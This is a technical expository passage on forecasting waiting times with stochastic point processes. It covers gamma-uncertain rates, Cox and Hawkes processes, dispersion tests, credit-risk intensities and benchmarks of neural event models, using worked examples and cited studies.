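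This formula uses the number of past events but not their dates. The dates help to estimate the shared curve f, but once the forecaster has f, the timing of a unit's own past events doesn't affect its forecast. If f is the hand-drawn line 0.2 + 0.05t and the prior for α is 1/α, the median wait is 0.89 months and the 90% point is 3.19 months. Treating the line as exact gives 0.84 and 2.66 months, so uncertainty about the overall level matters much less here than uncertainty about the slope did.

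Khribi applies the model to an airline's loyalty programme, estimating at the start of each month the chance that a frequent flyer will take at least 20 flights that year. Forecasters usually choose a gamma distribution for α because it keeps the calculations simple. Khribi instead uses the exponential of a polynomial in α as the density, which allows the rates a more flexible distribution, and finds that a polynomial of degree four works well for the airline data. The forecast then has no simple formula and needs numerical integration or simulation.

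### Learning from silence

When the rate is uncertain, a period without events also provides information about it. *Coming soon* (Cook, 2026) considers a pizza shop whose sign has promised for what seems to be over a year that it will open soon, and asks how the estimated wait should change each day. If the shop will open on a fixed but unknown date, each day brings the opening one day closer. If the opening resembles radioactive decay, with a known constant rate, the expected wait never changes. But Cook's own estimate grows every day, because something has evidently gone wrong. He suggests a reasonable estimate might shrink at first and grow later.

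An uncertain constant rate makes the estimate grow from the start. In the gamma example, u quiet months after month 12 leave the shape at 6 and raise the rate parameter to 12 + u, so the estimated rate becomes

6/(12 + u).

One quiet month lowers the estimated rate from 0.50 to 0.46 and lengthens the median wait from 1.47 to 1.59 months. A quiet year halves the estimated rate. The estimate falls even if the machine hasn't changed, because a quiet month is more likely when the rate is low, so observing one makes low rates more probable.

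The predictive distribution already includes this effect. The integral of 6/(12 + u) from 0 to s is 6 ln(1 + s/12), so the basic waiting-time formula gives (1 + s/12)^(−6), the same result as averaging over the gamma distribution. The basic formula therefore still works if its intensity is the forecaster's average rate, updated at each moment as if no event had yet come. *Optimal Encoding and Decoding for Point Process Observations* (2016) uses the general result that, for an observer who sees only the events, the intensity is the average of the hidden intensity given those events. This holds even when the events influence the hidden intensity.

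Cook also separates the chance that the shop ever opens from the time it takes to open if it does. As with the repaired machine, any chance that the event never comes makes the expected wait infinite. Suppose the chance that the shop never opens is 10% when the sign goes up, and that otherwise it opens at a constant rate of 0.5 a month. The median wait is initially 1.6 months. After three months without an opening, the chance that the shop never opens has grown to 33%, and the median remaining wait is 2.8 months. After about 4.4 months without an opening, that chance exceeds 50%, so the remaining wait no longer has a finite median.

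### A rate that keeps changing

A Cox process, also called a doubly stochastic Poisson process, has a hidden intensity that itself varies at random. Given its whole path, the events form an ordinary non-homogeneous Poisson process. The forecaster has to average twice, over what the rate might be now and over how it might change before the next event:

P(W > s) = E[exp(−∫ λ(u) du) | past events],

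with the integral running from t to t + s. As with a deterministic intensity, the path itself would not reveal the event times, which *Properties of Doubly Stochastic Poisson Process with affine intensity* (2011) proves for an intensity driven by Brownian motion (a continuous random path).

A simple case is the Markov-modulated Poisson process, whose rate switches between a few fixed values. *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations* (2007) shows that someone making decisions from such a process needs to track only the probability of each hidden state, given the events so far.

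*Asymptotically exact unweighted particle filter for manifold-valued hidden states and point process* (2019) gives the general equation for updating these probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability of state i, λᵢ its rate and λ̂ the average rate over all the states. Apart from the switching itself, pᵢ changes between events at the rate

pᵢ(λ̂ − λᵢ),

so the states with above-average rates gradually lose probability. When an event happens, pᵢ is multiplied by λᵢ/λ̂, and those states suddenly gain it.

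Suppose the machine in the example alternates between a quiet state with 0.25 breakdowns a month and a busy state with 0.75. Each state lasts ten months on average, and both are equally likely at month 0. Just after the breakdown at month 11.5, the machine has a 77% chance of being in the busy state. The next half month passes without a breakdown, which lowers that chance to 70%, so the average rate at month 12 is 0.60 breakdowns a month.

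The same calculation gives the forecast if we leave out the rescaling:

1. Start with a weight of 0.70 on the busy state and 0.30 on the quiet one.
2. Let each weight shrink at its own state's event rate, while switching moves weight between the states.
3. After s months, add the two weights. The sum is the chance that no event has yet come.

The median wait is 1.24 months and the 95th percentile is 7.0 months. A fixed rate of 0.60 per month would give 1.15 and 5.0 months. Part of the difference comes from not knowing which state the machine is in, and part from the chance that a busy machine becomes quiet during the wait.

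If month 13 passes without an event, the chance of the busy state falls to 56%, and after another quiet month to 44%. However long the silence lasts, the average rate never falls below 0.33, because a quiet machine may have just switched to busy. If the machine could not switch, a long enough silence would bring the average down to the quiet rate of 0.25. A forecaster can therefore learn less from silence, and from old events, when the machine can switch.

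With two states, the calculation fits in a spreadsheet, but it becomes much harder when the intensity can take any positive value. *Explicit Computations for a Filtering Problem with Point Process Observations* (2008), which applies these models to credit risk, describes the equations for the average rate as very difficult, if not impossible, to solve explicitly. The equation for the average, for instance, involves the average of λ², so it can't be solved on its own. Particle filters avoid these equations by simulating many copies of the hidden state and favoring those that better fit the observed events.

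### Rates driven by measured conditions

Sometimes the forecaster can measure variables that affect the rate, called covariates. Yara and Terada (2026) use the example of taxi pickups, which probably become more frequent in heavy rain and extreme temperatures. Given the weather, they model the pickups as a Poisson process with a fixed intensity. If the weather is unknown, the pickups form a Cox process.

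The next-event forecast therefore depends on whether the covariate is known in advance. School holidays are on the calendar, so the basic formula applies. For the weather, the forecaster has to average the formula's result over the possible paths. Suppose a machine breaks down at a rate of 0.9 a month in hot weather and 0.3 otherwise, and there is a one-in-three chance that next month is hot throughout. The chance of no breakdown is 41% in a hot month and 74% in a cooler one, which averages to 63%. Using the average rate of 0.5 instead gives 61%.

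Yara and Terada estimate the intensity with a deep neural network that takes the time and the covariates as inputs. They train it by maximum likelihood, the same criterion used to fit a polynomial, with an output function that prevents negative rates. Unlike in the polynomial case, they have many independent records, each with its own covariates, so they can learn how the whole intensity curve changes with the covariates without choosing a formula for it.

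Their simulations used between 100 and 10,000 records with about 30 events each. They compared the network with a kernel estimator, which averages over events at similar times and under similar conditions. In one design with a single covariate and 100 records, the kernel's error was 0.120 and the network's was 0.728. With five covariates and 10,000 records, the kernel's error was 0.144 and the network's was 0.019. So the network needs a lot of data and is most useful with several covariates.

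They also tested it on the firing of 12 neurons in the visual cortex, recorded while patterns appeared on a screen for a quarter of a second at a time. The covariates were the position and orientation of the pattern. They fitted the models to 2,417 presentations and scored them on 607 others. Using the covariates in a kernel estimator improved the log-likelihood by 0.389 per presentation over an estimate that ignored them, and the better of two networks improved it by 0.418. The simpler kernel estimator therefore achieved about 93% of the network's gain.

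The researchers knew which pattern was on the screen, so this experiment measures how well the intensity fits when the covariate is known. Someone forecasting next week's taxi pickups would also have to forecast the rain. An error in the rain forecast could easily outweigh the network's gain of 0.029 here.

### Rates that react to past events

The intensity of a Hawkes process is a background rate plus a contribution from every past event:

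λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

The function φ, called the kernel, is often αe^(−δx), so each event raises the rate by α and the effect then fades at rate δ. Each event directly triggers an average of α/δ further events, a number Rizoiu and colleagues call the branching factor, n. Those events can trigger others, so if n is less than 1, one background event leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) events, including itself.

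At the start of the record, the intensity is random because it depends on events that have not happened yet. At month 12, it is a known curve until the next event, because only an event can change it. Rasmussen proves that the basic formula gives the waiting time for any intensity of this kind, so the forecaster needs only the integral of the current curve.

Take μ = 0.25, α = 0.5 and δ = 1 for the example, which makes the branching factor 0.5 and the long-run average rate 0.5 a month. At month 12, the past events contribute 0.40 to the intensity, three-quarters of it from the event at month 11.5, so the rate is 0.65. Over the next s months,

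Λ = 0.25s + 0.40(1 − e^(−s)).

The table compares this model with the others for the six events. The hidden-state and self-exciting models have hand-picked coefficients that also give a long-run average of 0.5 events a month.

| Model | Rate at month 12 | Rate after a quiet month | Median wait (months) | 95% point (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, plug-in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 6.0 |
| Constant, gamma (6, 12) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 7.8 |
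| Two hidden states | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 7.0 |
| Self-exciting | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 10.4 |

The self-exciting model has the highest rate at month 12 but also the longest median wait, because the effect of recent events fades quickly. In that model the rate itself falls during the quiet month, whereas in the gamma model the month only changes the forecaster's estimate of the rate. The self-exciting forecast is still a plug-in forecast, since it uses fixed values of μ, α and δ. If those values are estimated from data, the forecaster should average over them as well.

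The kernel need not be exponential. Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026), in *Flexible Intensities Matter*, use linear splines for both the background rate and the kernel, and the cumulative intensity still has an exact formula. If past events can also lower the rate, they pass the sum through a function that keeps it positive, and must then compute the cumulative intensity numerically. A forecaster can also combine a Hawkes process with a hidden state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Nonlinear Filtering* (2019) notes that this hardly complicates updating the hidden state, because the contribution of past events is known once those events have been recorded.

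The basic formula works only until the next event, because the rate then jumps by α at a time that nobody knows in advance. Extending the current curve over the following year gives 3.4 expected events, but the correct number is 6.3 because the new events would trigger others. This average has a formula when the kernel is exponential. But finding the distribution of the second event's date requires an integral over the date of the first, and the third event requires a double integral, so simulation is usually easier.

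If the background is constant and the kernel decreases, the intensity can only fall between events, so thinning works well here. Rizoiu and colleagues use the current intensity as the ceiling and lower it after each rejected candidate. For an exponential kernel, they also describe a faster method, due to Dassios and Zhao, that rejects no candidates. It draws one waiting time from the constant background rate and another from the fading contribution of past events, and the shorter one gives the time to the next event. At month 12, the fading contribution adds up to only 0.40 expected events, so in 67% of draws the second waiting time is infinite and the next event comes from the background.

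## Choosing between a deterministic and a stochastic intensity

A deterministic intensity can seem like the wrong model for events that come without warning. *Adaptive Financial Fraud Detection in Imbalanced Data with Time-Varying Poisson Processes* models the fraud rate as a deterministic function of time. In the conclusion, Houssou, Bovay and Robert object to this assumption because fraud "can happen at any times; so it must be stochastic".

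Event times are random even at a constant rate, which contradicts this argument's unstated premise that an event which can happen at any time must have a random rate. A random rate would add another source of chance, but the unpredictability of individual frauds is not evidence of that extra randomness.

A stochastic intensity may still be right for fraud, because criminals change their methods and a bank can't know in advance when the next wave will start. But the evidence for this claim about the rate has to come from how much the number of frauds varies.

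### More variation than Poisson counts allow

A much better argument uses counts from comparable periods, such as successive Mondays at a call centre. It has three premises:

- If all Mondays share the same fixed intensity, their totals are independent Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean.
- The recorded totals vary more than this.
- The excess remains after the forecaster has allowed for everything known in advance, such as holidays and long-term growth.

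If the calls on any one Monday are Poisson, the level of the intensity must then vary unpredictably from Monday to Monday. A forecast from a single fixed curve gives too narrow a range for next Monday's total.

The size of the error follows from splitting the variance in two. Let Λ be the cumulative intensity for the day, which is now random. Given Λ, the count N has mean Λ and variance Λ, so

Var(N) = E[Var(N | Λ)] + Var(E[N | Λ]) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ).

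A fixed intensity sets the last term to zero. If Λ has mean m and a standard deviation of c × m, the ratio of variance to mean, called the index of dispersion, is

1 + c²m.

The same relative variation therefore matters far more when the counts are large. With c = 10%, the index is 1.06 for an average of six events and 11 for an average of 1,000. At an average of 1,000, the standard deviation is 105 instead of 32, so a fixed intensity gives a 95% range about 124 calls wide when it should be about 411.

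Making the rate random hardly changes the wait for the next call. If the rate has a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the 95% point of the wait is only 1.5% later than with a rate fixed at that mean. You can therefore ignore overdispersion of this size when forecasting the next call, but it matters when deciding how many people should work on Monday.

A random level also makes counts within a day depend on one another. For two intervals that don't overlap,

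Cov(N₁, N₂) = Cov(Λ₁, Λ₂),

so busy mornings tend to precede busy afternoons. Wang, Jaiswal and Honnappa (2020), in *Estimating Stochastic Poisson Intensities Using Deep Latent Models*, cite several analyses of call centres and hospitals in which the index of dispersion typically exceeds 1 and counts are correlated over time.

The argument depends on the calls being Poisson within each day, and they might not be. If customers always called in pairs, the index would be about 2 even with a fixed intensity, whether the calls were counted over an hour or a month. A random daily level makes the index larger for a day than for an hour, so comparing periods of different lengths can help to tell the two explanations apart.

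Event data sometimes cannot show whether a machine has an unknown constant rate or a rate that changes in response to events. Suppose each machine in a factory has its own constant rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape k and rate parameter d. After n events by time t, the forecaster's average rate for a machine is (k + n)/(d + t). A process in which each event actually raises the machine's rate by 1/(d + t), and quiet time lowers it, can follow the same formula. The two processes give every possible record the same probability, so no amount of event data can distinguish them. They also give the same forecasts, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them.

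### Testing the totals and testing the times

A dispersion test compares the totals from k comparable periods with their average N̄, using

D = Σ (Nᵢ − N̄)² / N̄.

If the totals are Poisson with equal means, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The three four-month periods of the running example have one, two and three events, so D = 1. When six events occur at a constant rate, D is smaller than 1 only if they split evenly, two per period. D is therefore at least 1 in 88% of cases, so the record contains no sign of overdispersion.

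That result is weak evidence, because the test had little chance of detecting variation in the rate. With six events per period and rates that vary by 10%, it takes about 1,500 periods to have an even chance of detecting the variation at the 5% level. With 100 events per period, it takes about ten. A trend would also increase D, so even a significant result from three successive periods would not show that the rate was random.

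Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, test the times of events instead of their totals. They cut the record into blocks of length L, each short enough for the rate to be nearly constant. Suppose a block has J events, at times T₁ to T_J after its start, and let T₀ = 0. For each event they calculate

Rⱼ = −(J + 1 − j) log[(L − Tⱼ) / (L − Tⱼ₋₁)].

If the events are Poisson with a constant rate within the block, these values are independent exponential draws with mean 1. Given the number of events, their times are independent and uniform over the block. Just after event j − 1, r = J + 1 − j events remain, scattered independently and uniformly over the remaining time. Let V be the fraction of that time left after the next event. V is below v exactly when all r events leave less than a fraction v of that time after them, which has probability vʳ.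 So Vʳ is uniform between 0 and 1, and Rⱼ = −r log V is exponential with mean 1.

In the last four months of the example, events fall 1, 2 and 3.5 months into the block, and the formula gives 0.86, 0.81 and 1.39. The two earlier blocks give 0.69, 0.58 and 1.10. Brown and colleagues compare the values with the exponential curve using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest distance between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Here it is 0.44, with a p-value of about 0.15. The six values, like the gaps themselves, are rather more similar than expected from a Poisson process, but not enough to reject one.

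They applied the test to calls at an Israeli bank's call centre. The 420 regular calls that arrived between 11:12 and 11:18 on all weekdays in November and December 1999 gave a statistic of 0.032 and a p-value of about 0.8. When they tested more than 48,000 regular calls together, the p-value fell to about 0.00007, although the statistic was only 0.009. With so many calls, the test can detect trivial departures from the model, including small changes of rate within the six-minute blocks. They had already added random fractions of a second to undo the rounding of the recorded times, which noticeably improved the fit.

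Nelson and Leemis (2020) knew of no other test of this kind for a single record, apart from later refinements. *Choosing arrival process models for service systems* (Kim and Whitt, 2014) presents one such refinement. The log test uses the gaps between events, so it would detect that buses arriving exactly every ten minutes don't follow a Poisson process. Those buses would pass a direct test of whether the times in each block are uniform, because they are spread evenly over the hour. Nguyen Van and Nguyen Xuan report that Kim and Whitt found the log test much better at detecting departures from a Poisson process. They also found that none of the fitting studies they reviewed had checked whether the real data were Poisson.

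A process can pass the log test even if its intensity is not fixed, because the test takes the number of events in each block as given and allows the blocks to have any rates. The call centre could have been twice as busy on some mornings as on others, for no known reason, and still have passed. The log test checks whether events are Poisson given the rate, while a dispersion test checks whether comparable periods have the same rate. A Cox process whose rate changes slowly should pass the log test and, given enough periods, fail the dispersion test.

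### What a single record cannot settle

Most forecasters have only one record, and a single record cannot distinguish a Cox process from a fixed intensity that follows the same path as the Cox process's rate. The likelihood of a Cox process is an average of Poisson likelihoods, one for each path the rate might have taken. An average can't exceed all the values that go into it, so at least one of those paths, treated as a fixed intensity, fits the record at least as well as the Cox process does.

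A model in which the machine switches at random between 0.25 and 0.75 breakdowns a month has a log-likelihood of −10.8 for the six events. A fixed curve that steps from 0.25 to 0.75 just before month 5 has a log-likelihood of −9.3, but this comparison is biased toward the fixed curve because the step's position was chosen after seeing the events. A penalty for choosing the position this way might reverse the ranking, but the forecaster would have to choose its size, which means deciding in advance which curves are plausible.

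Choosing between the two models means assuming how the rate will behave after month 12. If the fixed curve stays at 0.75 per month, the median wait is 0.92 months and the 95% point is 4.0 months. If the machine may switch back to its quiet state, the median is 1.24 months and the 95% point is 7.0 months. All six events happened by month 12, so we can't tell from them which assumption is right.

Repeated periods help because they show how much the intensity path tends to differ from one period to the next. No statistical test can rule out a model with a separate fixed curve for each of 200 past Mondays, but such a model gives no forecast for the next Monday. Forecasting it requires assuming that it resembles the past ones in some way. A natural assumption is that the daily levels are draws from one distribution, and the past Mondays then provide an estimate of its spread.

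Covariates reduce the variation that the forecaster has to treat as random. Suppose daily calls average 1,000 with a variance of 11,000, of which changes in the daily level contribute 10,000. If the weather explains three-quarters of those changes and the forecaster knows tomorrow's weather, the variance falls to 3,500 and the standard deviation from 105 to 59. What counts as random therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows, so two people with different information can reasonably use different models for the same calls.

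### The two models on the same day

Suppose the call centre expects 400 calls before noon and 600 after, and the level for the whole day has a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 10%. One morning, 460 calls arrive. At noon the usual rate is 100 calls an hour.

| Forecast | Fixed intensity | Random daily level |
|---|---|---|
| Calls all day, forecast at opening | 1,000 (SD 32) | 1,000 (SD 105) |
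| Calls after noon, forecast at noon | 600 (SD 24) | 672 (SD 38) |
| Median wait for the next call at noon | 25 seconds | 22 seconds |

The fixed model's afternoon forecast doesn't change after a busy morning, because its counts in separate periods are independent. Rescaling the curve by 460/400 = 1.15 to match the morning gives 690 calls for the afternoon, but this treats the whole excess as a sign of a busier day. The random-level model treats part of the excess as luck, so it multiplies the usual rate by (100 + 460)/(100 + 400) = 1.12.

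An intensity estimate can react too quickly. The most responsive estimate is the reciprocal of the latest gap between events. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Adaptive Intensity Estimation for Non-Stationary Point Processes* that this estimate has an infinite mean when the events are Poisson, because very short gaps produce enormous values.

The random-level model needs more data. One record is enough to fit a fixed curve roughly, but estimating how much the level varies from day to day takes many days of data. Twenty days would be enough to estimate the standard deviation of the daily total to within about 16%. The machine's owner has only one record and would have to take the spread from similar machines or guess.

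Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer a deterministic intensity over one with a gamma level, which adds only one coefficient and keeps the formulas simple. But the gamma level assumes that the whole day is equally busy or quiet relative to normal. Wang and colleagues note that such a model cannot reproduce how correlations between counts change over the day in many records. A rate that varies randomly during the day can reproduce these changes, but it accounts for most of the extra computation that stochastic models require.

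A daily level is also easy to explain to a manager, but it doesn't show why some days are busier. If the busy days all followed an advertising campaign, treating the level as random would hide a pattern the manager could have used. Self-exciting models are more informative in this respect. Zeng, Regol and Coates (2024), in *Interacting Diffusion Processes for Event Sequence Forecasting*, count interpretability among the advantages of the Hawkes process because its formula shows how one event affects the next. A neural network trained on the same events usually has no such formula.

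### Calls, emergencies and appointments

The best evidence on this choice from real data comes from service systems, because they record many comparable days. Kim and Whitt (2014), in *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?*, tested arrivals at a bank's call centre and at hospital emergency departments. Both sets of arrivals fitted a non-homogeneous Poisson process, but only after Kim and Whitt had dealt with rounded arrival times, time blocks in which the rate changed too much, and overdispersion from combining different days.

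Correcting for rounding and badly chosen blocks makes the test fairer because both are faults in the analysis, whereas overdispersion reflects real variation between days. The data pass the test when each day is allowed its own rate, but a forecaster doesn't know next Monday's rate and so can't remove the variation this way. The result therefore supports a fixed curve within a day whose level is known, but not the same curve at the same level for every Monday.

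*Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?* finds that even a deterministic rate as simple as a sine wave is consistent with arrivals at an emergency department and a bank's call centre. *Multifactor Poisson and Gamma-Poisson Models for Call Center Arrival Times* finds the non-homogeneous Poisson assumption reasonable for a call centre but also considers gamma-Poisson models, in which the rate is random.

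Daily totals can also vary too little for a Poisson model. *Poisson and non-Poisson properties in appointment-generated arrival processes* studies an appointment-based endocrinology clinic. Arrivals within each day were consistent with a non-homogeneous Poisson process, but the daily totals varied less than Poisson counts would, presumably because the appointment schedule keeps them steady. A random intensity can't explain this, because Var(Λ) can only add to the variance of the totals. The paper proposes a model with normally distributed daily totals, whose variance can be smaller than their mean.

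### Default dates and credit spreads

The fraud study's approach comes from credit risk, where analysts model a company's default as a random event with an intensity. Only a company's first default matters in that setting, so a deterministic intensity is less limiting than it is for repeated events.

Suppose today's market prices imply a probability S(T) that the company survives to each future date T. A random intensity gives S(T) = E[exp(−∫λ(u) du)], with the integral running from today to T. But the fixed intensity

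λ(T) = −d log S(T) / dT

reproduces all those probabilities exactly. Prices that depend only on whether the company has defaulted by each date can therefore never show that its intensity is random.

The difference appears in credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default. Suppose the default intensity is 2% this year and will be either 1% or 3% next year, with equal probability. The chance of surviving next year is the average of e^(−0.01) and e^(−0.03), or 98.02%. A fixed intensity of 1.995% gives the same chance. If lenders recover nothing after a default and want no extra reward for risk, next year's spread in the fixed model is certain to be about 2%. A contract that pays out if the spread exceeds 2.5% would be worthless in that model, but under the random intensity it has an even chance of paying if the company survives this year.

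A deterministic intensity is enough to forecast the date of default, but a stochastic one is needed to describe how the market's forecast of that date may change. The same is true of any next-event forecast. When the breakdown rate was constant but uncertain, the falling curve 6/(12 + u) gave the correct distribution for the time of the next breakdown. The curve stops being correct once that breakdown happens, because the breakdown raises the estimated rate. Market prices also usually include a reward for bearing risk, in which case the intensity they imply overstates the real chance of default.

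### A random intensity learned from simulated traffic

Wang and colleagues measured the error caused by leaving randomness out of the rate. They simulated traffic whose rate drifts towards 80 arrivals per unit of time while fluctuating at random, and trained neural networks to learn the drift and the fluctuations from repeated records. For comparison, they used Zheng and Glynn's maximum likelihood method to fit a deterministic intensity made of two straight lines. They also tested a case where the true intensity was deterministic. The table gives the mean and variance of the total count.

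| True intensity | Quantity | True process | Random-intensity fit | Fixed-intensity fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Mean | 247 | 240 | 248 |
| Random | Variance | 1,570 | 2,518 | 237 |
| Fixed | Mean | 146 | 147 | 149 |
| Fixed | Variance | 146 | 156 | 159 |

When the true intensity was random, the fixed fit had the more accurate mean but less than a sixth of the correct variance. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so the fixed fit, with a mean of 248, also had a variance of 248. If the totals are roughly normal, its 95% range would contain only about 55% of them. The random-intensity fit's variance was 60% too large, so its 95% range would contain about 99%. For someone deciding how much capacity to provide, too wide a range is probably the less harmful error, but it can lead them to provide more than they need.

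When the true intensity was fixed, the two fits were nearly the same, so allowing for randomness reduced accuracy very little. The random model may perform less well in practice, because the simulations used the same general kind of process that the method assumes, and the networks in the main experiments learned from 200 independent records. A forecaster with one record, or with traffic that behaves differently, could get much worse results.

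### Following the rate as events arrive

Qin and colleagues use a version of the Kalman filter to keep a running estimate of the rate, without using a fixed curve or fully modelling the random path. In each short time step, the filter compares the number of events with the number expected and moves the estimate part of the way towards the new count. Poisson noise grows with the rate λ, and they assume that the rate's own random changes are proportional to λ. In the simplest version, the best step size then grows as √λ, so the method effectively averages over a period that shrinks as 1/√λ. An update takes about 30 microseconds, however long the record is.

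They tested the method on 6.2 million records of Bitcoin trades from 10 and 11 October 2025, which included a period of market stress. The other forecasts in the table are moving averages that give exponentially less weight to older trades, each with its own time scale. The table gives each forecast's average log-likelihood per second, where higher is better.

| Method | Before the stress | During | After |
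|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive filter | −13.36 | −40.30 | −14.54 |
| Moving average, 5 seconds | −12.86 | −40.53 | −14.83 |
| Moving average, 10 seconds | −12.42 | −40.55 | −14.38 |
| Moving average, 15 seconds | −12.27 | −40.98 | −14.27 |
| Moving average, 300 seconds | −12.61 | −53.49 | −14.74 |

The adaptive filter scored best only during the stress, and by only 0.23. Before the stress, all four moving averages did better, including the very slow one. A trader who had to pick one method in advance could reasonably choose the ten-second average, which came close to the best score in all three periods. The adaptive filter is useful because it doesn't require the trader to choose a time scale. Its averaging period ranged from 0.22 seconds at the peak to about 90 seconds overnight.

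Every method here assumes that the rate can change unpredictably, so the test doesn't compare random with fixed intensities. It does show that tracking the rate isn't enough for a good forecast. At 26 trades a second, a typical rate in quiet periods, a Poisson forecast with the correct rate would score about −3 if the trades were Poisson. The best score in the quiet period before the stress was −12.27. The counts must therefore vary far more around even the best of these estimates than Poisson counts would, probably because trades come in bursts within a second or two. A forecast with a wider distribution, such as the negative binomial, might have improved the score by more than any of the differences in the table.

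Qin and colleagues warn that the filter becomes less accurate when there is about one event or fewer per time step, because it treats the counts as roughly normally distributed. With six events a year, a time step would have to last most of a year to include several events, so the method would not help the machine's owner.

### Neural models and simple baselines

Neural event models let the intensity depend on the past most flexibly, because a network learns that dependence from data. Bosser and Ben Taieb (2023), in *On the Predictive Accuracy of Neural Temporal Point Process Models*, compared many of these models with a Hawkes process and a constant-rate Poisson process on 15 real data sets, including taxi pickups, hospital records and online posts. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they had used different data and set-ups.

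Most of the neural models forecast arrival times better. On the data sets that also record each event's type, the best model, which uses a mixture of log-normal distributions for the gaps between events, had an average rank of 1.5 out of 11 for timing, compared with 7.6 for the Hawkes process and 10.8 for the constant rate. The neural Hawkes process, though flexible, only slightly outperformed the constant rate. The ordinary Hawkes process was the best on average at predicting the type of event.

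The data weaken the case for the neural models somewhat. Bosser and Ben Taieb warn that seven of the 15 data sets may be unsuitable for comparing models, because most models do about equally well on them. They also found that a network given only the most recent events often did about as well as one given the whole history. This suggests much of the useful information is in the last few events, which a simple self-exciting model also uses.

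The study doesn't test a deterministic intensity that varies with time, so beating its constant-rate Poisson baseline shows only that the rate isn't constant. An intensity that repeats daily might have closed part of the gap for taxi pickups, which presumably depend on the time of day. In Yara and Terada's more recent experiment on neurons, the baseline was stronger and the neural network's advantage was much smaller.

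Errors can accumulate in longer forecasts because most neural models predict one event at a time and use each prediction as input for the next. Zeng and colleagues instead generate up to 20 future events together and report better long-range forecasts than earlier models. Errors can also accumulate in any model that reacts to events, even a simple Hawkes process, because a simulated event that comes too early raises the rate for the events after it. With a deterministic intensity, a mistimed event doesn't change the later rate, but an error in the intensity curve still affects every later forecast.
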